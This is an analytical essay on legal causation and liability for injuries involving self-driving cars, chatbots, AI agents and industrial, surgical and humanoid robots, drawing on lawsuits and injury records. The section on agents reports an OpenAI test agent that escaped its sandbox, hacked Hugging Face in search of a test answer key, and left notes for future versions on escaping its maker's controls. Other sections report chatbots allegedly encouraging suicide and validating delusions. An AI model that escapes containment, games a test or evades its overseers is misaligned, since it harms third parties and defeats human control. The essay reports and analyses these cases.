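Under the directness view, responsibility depends on whether anyone made a free and informed choice in the events leading to the injury. The same defendants are often responsible under the rival view, which is based on foresight and control.

| Death or injury | Directness points to | Foresight and control point to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Litton | Litton, and Ford if it left the lockout off | Litton paid, and Ford was immune |
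| Herzberg | Uber | Uber and Vasquez | Uber settled, and Vasquez pleaded guilty |
| San Francisco pedestrian | The Nissan's driver, and Cruise for the dragging | The same two | Cruise settled, and the driver fled |
| Benavides and Angulo | McGee and Tesla, in unclear shares | McGee and Tesla | 67 per cent to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla |

Benavides is hard to classify on the directness view because McGee pressed the accelerator while Autopilot steered. Tesla's claim that McGee was solely responsible is still inconsistent with that view, since he never chose to hit anyone and was mistaken about what the car would do. Foresight explains more of the reasoning in the case, because the plaintiffs relied on Tesla's records of McGee's earlier lapses and Bloom described the dangers of the design as foreseeable. It also partly explains the split, since McGee had the last chance to prevent the crash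 and Tesla had three months of warnings about him.

Ford paid nothing towards the award and only Vasquez faced charges because of immunity and the burden of proof. Neither view explains these outcomes, which limits what anyone can infer from who ends up paying.

A suit filed in Texas in June 2026 over the death of Martha Avila could better distinguish between the two views. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) leaves open whether automation or negligent driving causes deaths like hers. The driver reportedly pressed the accelerator all the way down, and The Next Web (2026) expects Tesla's lawyers to argue that this broke the chain of causation. McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20 per cent of the way.

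Responsibility depends more on why the driver pressed the accelerator than on how far he pressed it. If he mistook it for the brake, he did not make an informed choice, so on the directness view his mistake does not excuse Tesla. On the foresight view, Tesla would be responsible only if it should have expected such mistakes and its system made them more likely or failed to guard against them. If the driver instead floored the accelerator deliberately, knowing that the car would no longer brake for him, he would be almost entirely responsible on the directness view. On the foresight view, Tesla could still bear some responsibility if its records showed that other drivers did the same.

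## How courts assign responsibility for harm that comes through software

Tesla could dispute why its car crashed, but not that the car hit the Tahoe. A chatbot company can dispute much more, because its product supplied only words and a person then did the physical act. That person may be a user who dies or a user who attacks someone else. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on other computer systems, may cause harm without any later human act. The rulings discussed here all came before trial, so none found a company liable.

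### Suicide as a superseding cause

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. If a careless driver injures a woman and she takes her own life months later, the driver pays for her injuries but not for her death, even if she would have lived without the accident. The reasoning resembles Hart and Honoré's principle that a free and informed choice relieves whoever acted earlier of responsibility.

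Most of the exceptions cover people who did not choose freely or whom the defendant had a duty to protect. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the driver is liable if the accident caused a mental illness that left the woman unable to understand what she was doing or resist the impulse. Jails and psychiatric hospitals can be liable because they have custody of people they know are at risk, as the police did in *Reeves*. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court added that someone who deliberately causes serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

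Lawsuits against chatbot companies contain allegations that resemble each exception. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old user of OpenAI's ChatGPT, died by suicide in 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to cut himself off from other people, which made him dependent on it and severely depressed. They also allege that OpenAI designed it to act as an unlicensed therapist and that it deliberately encouraged his suicide. The therapist comparison is the hardest to fit into the traditional exceptions, because a hospital's duty comes largely from its power to supervise and restrain a patient, which a chatbot company lacks.

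### What the Garcia order decided

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he was addicted to it within a couple of months. He fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and he quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character what it would think if he could come home right now. It replied, "please do my sweet king", and he took his own life moments later.

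Accounts of the earlier conversations differ. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a message from the lawsuit that appears to encourage him. Four legal scholars write in Techdirt's *Human Problems* that, according to the complaint, the system promptly stopped exchanges in which he raised suicide. The two accounts could both be true if they describe different conversations.

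Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one claim and let the others proceed (*Order*, 2025).

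Under Florida law, a person is ordinarily not liable for someone else's suicide without a legal duty, which can come from having custody and control of the person who died. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, and Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for treating control over an app as a substitute. But Conway then applied a more general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must reduce the risk or take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, so Conway found that they owed a duty. Conway did not explain how this general rule fits with the special one for suicide, which seems to me the weakest part of the order.

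Conway decided very little about causation. She never discussed whether Setzer's suicide was a superseding cause, and she considered proximate cause only for the claim that the company failed to warn of the app's dangers. In Florida, such a claim fails if the plaintiff didn't read the warning or already knew the risks. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway accepted this as enough. An informed choice can therefore still protect a company, but the relevant choice here was a parent's decision to let a child use the app.

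The claim Conway dismissed, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed partly because there was no physical contact. Her court had previously held that such claims typically require offensive physical contact, and all of Setzer's conversations took place through his phone or other devices. Her second reason was that the conduct was directed at Setzer and his mother was not there to witness it, so his mother's claim would have failed even if there had been physical contact with him.

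Google stayed in the case although its connection to Setzer was less direct than Character Technologies'. Garcia alleged that Google built the underlying model but refused to release it on safety grounds, that its engineers then left to found Character Technologies, and that Google supplied the new company with computing services. Conway held that Google could be liable on these allegations, both as the maker of a component and for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. Google has said that it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

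In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit and related ones in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No jury therefore considered whether the app caused Setzer's death. The free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Law professor Eric Goldman warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

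### Product or service

Strict liability for defects applies only to products, so Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was one. The *Restatement (Third)* defines products as tangible goods and other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in similar enough ways. Courts generally do not count ideas, words or images as products. They disagree about social media platforms. One California judge said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product liability claims over specific functions of several platforms.

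Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, let characters imitate human mannerisms, and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from such defects, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions, such as what its characters said. She relied partly on a Florida case in which the judge treated Lyft's app as a product after someone struck by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

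A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the content of its messages. The mannerisms in Garcia's complaint, such as stuttering and "Uhm", reach the user as text, just as encouragement does. Conway's approach may also make causation harder to prove. A family can fairly easily argue that a message encouraged a boy to harm himself, but to blame a missing age check, they must show that the check would have kept him off the app or changed his conversations.

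| What the plaintiff must prove | Strict product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The software is a product | Yes | No |
| The software had a defect | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The company was careless | No | Yes |
| The defect or carelessness caused the injury | Yes | Yes |

As the first row shows, whether a machine has a physical body matters legally, regardless of the length of the causal chain. A robot arm is tangible, so its maker can hardly deny that it is a product. If dosing software sets a pump too high, the patient can sue over a defective pump. If the same software recommends the same dose on a website, its maker can argue that it provided a service. The patient would then have to prove carelessness, and that requirement could affect the result as much as the fact that he swallowed the pills himself.

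### The suits against OpenAI

Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes the suit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help him draft a note. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. The order did not decide who was responsible for any death.

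By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest plaintiffs include the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. The father alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices are product defects, while OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

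Ayanian writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The California case he cites was a tax dispute over programs delivered on punch cards, so it is weak support for exempting a chatbot from product liability. Even if OpenAI defeated the product liability claims, the litigation could continue because the families also claim negligence.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the suits, using details from the plaintiffs' motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of these rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The range of ages could help show how much weight courts give to the user's choice. If ChatGPT behaved much the same way towards the youngest and the oldest, OpenAI would still be less responsible for the older man's death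 on the directness view, provided he could choose freely. On the foresight view, his age matters mainly if it made the danger harder to anticipate.

Some suits concern users who did not mean to hurt themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor alleges bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

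The rule about suicide does not apply to these users. Like the patient in the dosing example, they may have had no way to tell that the advice was wrong. OpenAI could point to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. ABA Journal notes that such warnings helped it defeat a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him. But a patient cannot tell from a general warning whether a particular dosing schedule is wrong.

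### Many causes, free choices and protected speech

Scholars writing for Techdirt give the fullest version of the defence. Suicide has no single cause, and the risk rises with trauma, isolation, money troubles and access to a gun. Setzer had several known risk factors, and nobody can be sure why he died. Even if he would have lived without the app, they argue, the link between a general-purpose tool and a suicide is usually too weak to establish proximate cause. They add that a chatbot's output depends heavily on what the user types.

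A chatbot can be one of several causes of a death. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, and a chatbot and a gun in the house could both be substantial factors. Uncertainty about whether the chatbot contributed to a particular death is a more serious problem. OpenAI revealed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week, according to JURIST. A company with that figure can hardly say it did not expect suicidal users. But with so many of them, some who die after talking to ChatGPT would have died anyway. A family therefore needs evidence about the person who died, such as messages that show how his plans changed during the conversations.

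OpenAI and Character Technologies can also argue that the user chose to act. Garcia answers that her son's suicide was the predictable result of months of manipulation, according to a summary by Tech Justice Law, a group that brings such suits. Under the risk standard, if a careful designer would have guarded against the user's reaction, that reaction cannot excuse the company.

I find this reply convincing, but it works only if the company was careless. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to discourage self-harm and direct users to help, and tests it thoroughly, but a determined adult still gets around the safeguards and dies by suicide. His death was foreseeable in a general sense, but the company did what a careful designer would do. The lawyer James Gatto made a similar point to ABA Journal when he asked, "Was it a user issue? Were there safeguards?"

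Strict liability could make the company pay even then, if a court found a defect. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who objects that courts see the harm in front of them but not the benefits of AI elsewhere. Companies might then withhold systems that do more good than harm. The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to a surgical robot that usually saves lives, so it does not justify exempting only software.

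Character Technologies defended itself on free-speech grounds, comparing Garcia's suit to a 1980s case against Ozzy Osbourne, in which parents blamed his song "Suicide Solution" for their son's death. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised about whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides what to remove from a website. A later court could answer that question in the company's favour.

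Osbourne's song was the same for every listener, whereas a chatbot may answer someone who has just told it that he is suicidal. That makes the danger easier to foresee, but the answer may still be speech, since a letter to one person is speech too. If courts decide that the output is speech, families may have to focus their claims on features such as age checks, which are easier to regulate without penalising a message but harder to connect to a death.

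### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have mostly avoided the question of why a particular user died. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*).

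A state that enforces a consumer protection law generally has to show that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, not that its conduct caused a specific death, so the user's final choice is a much weaker defence. The same theory would also apply to a company that falsely advertised a robotic arm as safe.

Bernard and Hendrix found that the examples in the complaints focus on physical harm and on things that can lead to it, including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the reinforcement of delusions. The complaints also cite bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. The states presumably expect judges and the public to take bodily injury more seriously, even where the law does not require it.

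Other investigations had not led to a lawsuit when news outlets reported on them. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena covers, among other things, ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

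### When the user attacks someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. Her estate alleges that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

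Her estate is suing in state court over the killing, and his estate is suing in federal court over the suicide, according to Daily Journal (2026). In April 2026 the judge in the federal case refused to pause or dismiss it while the state case went ahead. He said the state case might not resolve everything in the federal one, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He made no finding about whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

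The estates of Adams and her son, Soelberg, blame much the same ChatGPT conversations in their suits, but the two deaths came about in different ways. Adams had no chance to reject what ChatGPT told her son, so no choice of hers can count against her estate. The two people beside the Tahoe in the Tesla case were in a similar position. A jury could assign Soelberg part of the fault for his own death and reduce what his estate recovers.

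Soelberg's decision to kill also comes between ChatGPT and Adams's death. If he attacked her because of a delusion, he did not make an informed choice, so even the directness view would not necessarily excuse OpenAI. Like the men who threw Shepherd's squib onwards, Soelberg may have believed he was protecting himself, but the danger was imaginary, and ChatGPT had allegedly told him it was real. On the foresight view, OpenAI's responsibility depends mainly on whether a careful designer would have expected that agreeing with a paranoid user about a named person could put that person at risk. I think a jury could reasonably find that a careful designer would have expected this.

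A woman sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of the first argument depends heavily on what the gunman typed, and it is stronger if he never revealed his plan.

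Earlier cases about violent entertainment favour OpenAI. In one that Conway discussed, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. But a game's maker usually doesn't know what a player intends to do, whereas a chatbot company may have a record of the whole conversation. That doesn't mean the company must read every conversation, which would intrude on the privacy of millions of people who are planning no harm.

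A company has less excuse once someone has warned it about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered his account to stay blocked. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. Because the order was meant to prevent an injury, the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had caused one. If the man had regained access and attacked her, OpenAI could not have said it knew nothing about him.

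### Agents that act on other systems

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of an agent powered by two of its models, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test was supposed to run in isolation, but the agent exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in search of an answer key for the test. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general described the incident in a letter to OpenAI, based on public reporting. By Hugging Face's count, the agent took more than 17,000 hostile actions over several days. OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

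In a letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could run them safely. They wrote that the company "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter was not a lawsuit, but Iowa's suit in October included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

This harm is more direct than harm through advice. Nobody at Hugging Face asked the agent for anything or had a chance to refuse, and no human decision came between the agent's escape and the intrusion. In that respect, Hugging Face was much like a worker struck by a robot arm. A court also cannot treat the agent as a free person whose choice relieves its maker of responsibility. Foreseeability also supports holding OpenAI responsible, because it was testing the agent's ability to hack. The letter also cites earlier warning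 signs, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

Hugging Face might still find it harder to recover its losses than an injured worker would. Laws against computer intrusion usually require intentional access, and OpenAI apparently did not intend for its agent to leave the test. A negligence claim for lost money or data could fail under the economic loss rule, which protected IBM in 1994. The kind of injury can therefore matter more than how directly it was caused, since a person physically injured through a long causal chain may have a better claim than a company whose files an agent deletes directly.

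Agents can also harm the people who use them. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy up his server, and it deletes his customer records. He chose to delegate the task before the agent selected what to delete. If a chatbot had only recommended the command, he could have checked it before typing it in. The agent's maker has more control over this harm than over the effects of advice, but its contract with the owner may limit what he can claim.

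The maker could try to shift responsibility to the owner by having the agent ask for permission before it deletes anything. If the request lists the customer records and states that they cannot be recovered, an owner who agrees has made an informed choice and should bear most of the responsibility. If it mentions only "unused files", he is no better informed than the Therac-25 operators were when they pressed their keys. If a court treated approval as a superseding cause in both cases, companies could escape liability by adding a confirmation button.

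## What records of robot injuries show about causes

Lawsuits are a poor sample of the harm that robots do, because they include only people who found a company to sue and a lawyer willing to take the case. Government injury records also cover people who never sued, so they are a better way to test whether robot harms have short, obvious causal chains, as people usually assume when they contrast a robot arm with a chatbot.

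### Forty-one deaths at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), used the federal census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its brief descriptions of the deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved.

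The last step in these deaths was usually direct. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary and seven were mobile. Six were die-casting or injection-moulding robots, four were forklifts, four were welders and three were presses. The rest either had no type given in the description or belonged to groups too small to publish.

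The earlier steps in these deaths are less obvious. At least 24 of the workers died during maintenance, 12 of them while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true number is probably higher, since the older descriptions were shorter and often left out what the worker was doing. Traditional industrial robots mostly stand in cages or cells that keep people away from them, so a full explanation of a maintenance death has to cover why the worker was inside and why the machine could still move, as well as how it hit him.

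### Why an earlier count was higher

NIOSH (2017) had announced 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's count covers two more years but is 20 lower. According to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), the 61 came from the same census, so different data sources cannot explain the gap.

Neither the announcement nor Layne's paper explains it. The most likely reason is that Layne checked the matches more strictly or defined a robot more narrowly. Layne excluded deaths whose descriptions mentioned a robot only as part of the worker's usual job. Such false matches are common in injury records. For example, a search for "robot" in the accident database of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, returns a record of an employee who died of natural causes (OSHA's *Accident Search Results*).

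NIOSH now cites 41 deaths in its overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*. Layne thinks the search missed some deaths whose descriptions used other words, so the true number may be higher. The drop from 61 to 41 therefore doesn't show that robots became safer. In Layne's figures, deaths stayed fairly level, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years.

### Injuries that did not kill

Employers must report to OSHA when an employee loses an eye, has an amputation or is hospitalized because of a work injury. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

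*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which draws on analyses of OSHA data, lists pinching and pinning among the most common mechanisms of injury. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, since a worker can stand in a safe place and still reach into a dangerous one. The number of lost fingers partly reflects the reporting rule, which counts an amputated fingertip as a severe injury but usually excludes a badly bruised hand.

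A newer federal study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), includes minor injuries. Reviewers rejected more than half of the 2,399 claims that matched the study's keywords. About 85 per cent of the 1,076 they kept involved no more than a week off work.

| How the injury happened | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
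| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Overexertion or strain | 222 | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Harmful substances or surroundings | 93 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 24 | 2.2% | 1.3% |

More than 40 per cent of the claims were for something other than a contact injury. A worker who strains his back lifting a robot's parts has a robot-related injury, but few people would say the robot hurt him. In 165 of the contact injuries, the worker struck an object rather than the other way round. Only 445 claims, or 41 per cent of the total, involved an object striking the worker or catching part of his body, and that object may not have been the robot.

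The robot had no power in 202 claims, or 28 per cent of those for which reviewers could tell whether it was on. These injuries involved the machine's body but not its movement, and software played little or no part in them.

The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they lacked the employee numbers needed to calculate injury rates. Each claim describes the accident in one to three sentences, and in 55 per cent of cases reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, so the study can't show how well cages worked.

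### A death in a die-casting plant

A full investigation records a much longer causal chain than a claim form. On 21 July 1984 a 34-year-old man was running a die-casting system at a Michigan plant. A robot took each casting from one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press, in a 27-step cycle that took about a minute. At about one o'clock he entered the area within the robot's reach. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel pole, and he died five days later.

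CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) called this the first documented robot death in the United States. Robert Williams had died at the Ford plant in 1979, so the agency at first had no record of his death.

Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, describe what NIOSH's investigators found about a month after the accident. The man had an air hose with him and may have been clearing scrap metal from the floor. Nobody saw the accident, but the operator of the next machine heard the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes and then went to check. The robot had stalled against the man's body but was still pressing on his chest because its program was still driving it to complete a movement. Co-workers could not free him with the robot's handheld controller and had to fetch one from another robot. The medical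 examiner found no crushed bones or organs. The man's heart and breathing had stopped, and the lack of oxygen destroyed his brain.

| Part of the chain | What investigators found | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot movement | The robot kept pressing after it stalled | The maker, by having it reverse when blocked |
| Worker's position | He was between the robot and the pole | The worker, and supervisors who enforced the rules |
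| Guarding | Safety rails left gaps 32 and 19 inches wide | The employer |
| Training | A week-long course warned him not to enter | The maker, which ran the course, and the employer |
| Layout | A pole meant to restrain the arm created the trap | Whoever planned the work station |

Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the man's own behaviour may have been the main factor. He had finished the course three weeks earlier, and co-workers had warned him after seeing him inside the area while the robot was running. But their account also gives reason to think the installation contributed. The company had bought a used robot and fitted it into an existing production line. Rails with gaps will not stop someone who means to get in, and the company afterwards put up a chain-link fence.

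It is hard to say whether the man made an informed choice. He knew he was not supposed to be there, and presumably knew the arm could hit him. But neither he nor the managers had noticed that the back of the robot passed dangerously close to the pole. On the directness view, his choice only partly excuses the others, because he did not know about the danger that killed him. Foresight and control also point to shared responsibility. The employer could have foreseen that someone would walk through the gaps and get hurt, and Cardozo's approach does not require it to have foreseen that the pole would trap him.

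### When a person sets the machine moving

People often trigger robot injuries unintentionally. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a death at a water-bottling warehouse in 2015. A driverless forklift stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstruction, probably a piece of plastic caught on its forks. Investigators believe a worker bent down to remove it without pressing the emergency stop. The forklift was designed to restart once the obstruction was gone, so removing the plastic restarted it, and the forks came down on him. In another case, an operator wearing a demolition robot's remote control at his waist bumped the control against the robot, which moved and pinned him to a wall.

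Sometimes a co-worker's action triggers the injury. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports that a colleague who didn't know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. One of four Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues summarise happened in much the same way about forty years earlier.

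These cases appear to be typical. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns, and "unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60 per cent of the reports.

In many robot accidents, therefore, a human act comes between the maker and the injury, as when a nurse gives an overdose, and the person acting is often just as uninformed. The man who removed the plastic did not choose to start the forklift, and the colleague at the control panel did not know that anyone was in danger. The injuries are still direct by De Grey's standard. This similarity between robots and software is easy to miss when a record describes only the final blow and leaves out the human act before it.

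The categories used in injury records can also imply who was to blame. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 and attributed 237 to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest group, 148 accidents, involved workers going near dangerous places or parts. On those figures alone, workers seem to have caused most of their own injuries.

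The researchers then suggested that heavy workloads, haste, tight deadlines, staff shortages and missing safety devices might explain the behaviour. Employers control most of these factors. This second analysis is more speculative than the first because the accident descriptions can't show that a deadline made a particular worker hurry. But choosing to stop at "unsafe behaviour" tends to produce what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

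### Surgeons and robots acting together

In robotic surgery, the surgeon moves controls at a console, and the robot's instruments reproduce the movements inside the patient. This doesn't fit neatly into a chain in which one party acts after another. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2000 and 2013. Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, was one of the researchers.

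The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, but about three-quarters concerned malfunctions with no reported injury. In 14.7 per cent of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. Electrical arcing occurred in 10.5 per cent, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6 per cent. In 7.3 per cent, the surgical team had to stop using the robot and continue by another method.

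Suppose an instrument with cracked insulation burns a patient while the surgeon is using it to seal a blood vessel. The burn would not have happened without the crack, or without the surgeon switching on the current at that spot. These but-for causes act at the same moment, so neither intervenes after the other. It helps to ask whether the surgeon could have seen the crack, how many times the hospital had reused the instrument, and whether the maker knew that the insulation wore out, but not who was closest to the injury.

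A report to the FDA rarely answers those questions, and the agency warns that a report does not prove that a device caused the harm. One advantage of the study over the workplace records is that the researchers could estimate how many robotic operations took place. They found about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures. That figure counts only reported events and includes some complications that could have occurred in any operation.

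### The humanoid that kicked a child

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at the Urumqi Botanical Garden in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the stomach. Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child* describes a video of the kick in which the child doubles over. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree. There were reportedly no clear barriers, and the boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt.

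The video clearly shows the robot's kick hitting the child, but it doesn't show who or what was controlling the robot. The database entry says the cause of the kick is not established. It lists remote-control systems among the technologies allegedly involved, but that is not evidence that someone was steering the robot. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* calls the performance "pre-scripted" and blames poor crowd control, but offers no evidence about the robot's programming.

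Who is responsible depends partly on how the robot was being controlled, though the kick would look the same in each case. If the robot was repeating a fixed routine, the main failure was probably letting children stand within reach, which the organiser could have prevented. If someone was steering it, that person may have had a chance to stop the kick. If its software chose or adjusted the movement, Unitree or whoever wrote that software would have more to explain.

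In an earlier incident, a robot that appeared to kick a man on its own may have been copying him. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, treats the case as an example of the risk of AI-driven robots malfunctioning. Mugglehead's *Martial arts tech fail*, apparently about the same video, reports that the man was wearing a motion-capture suit and that the robot was copying his movements with a delay. If so, the robot's motors supplied the force, but it kicked him because he had just kicked.

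In a later, more serious case, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration at a science museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). Her family settled with the museum's operator. The settlement does not establish what controlled the robot, but earlier videos had already made it easy to foresee the danger of letting children stand near a kicking robot.

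### What incident databases can and cannot count

Each of these injuries happened to an identifiable person at a particular place and time, so a report can be filed even when nobody understands the cause. Many software harms lack all three. A chatbot may contribute to a user's suicide through months of conversations on a phone, and the death certificate may not mention it. An automated system may wrongly reject thousands of loan applicants who never learn that software was involved. There are exceptions, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which left a detailed record of the agent's actions.

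The AI Incident Database covers both robots and software, but it relies on outside reports. Its entry on the Xinjiang kick links to five, including an article about insurance for robots. A filmed kick that caused no serious injury can get that much coverage, while a private conversation with a chatbot may stay unknown until a family finds the messages and sues. The database may also include deaths that a chatbot didn't cause, because the claims in lawsuits that make the news may be wrong.

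Suppose that in one year robots seriously injure 100 people and chatbots contribute to 1,000 serious injuries. If databases record 80 of the robot injuries and 50 of the chatbot injuries, robots will wrongly appear to be the bigger problem. If the databases also attributed to chatbots 60 injuries that would have happened without them, the chatbot count would rise to 110. Chatbots would then correctly appear to be the bigger problem, but only because the wrongly attributed injuries made up for some of the missing ones.

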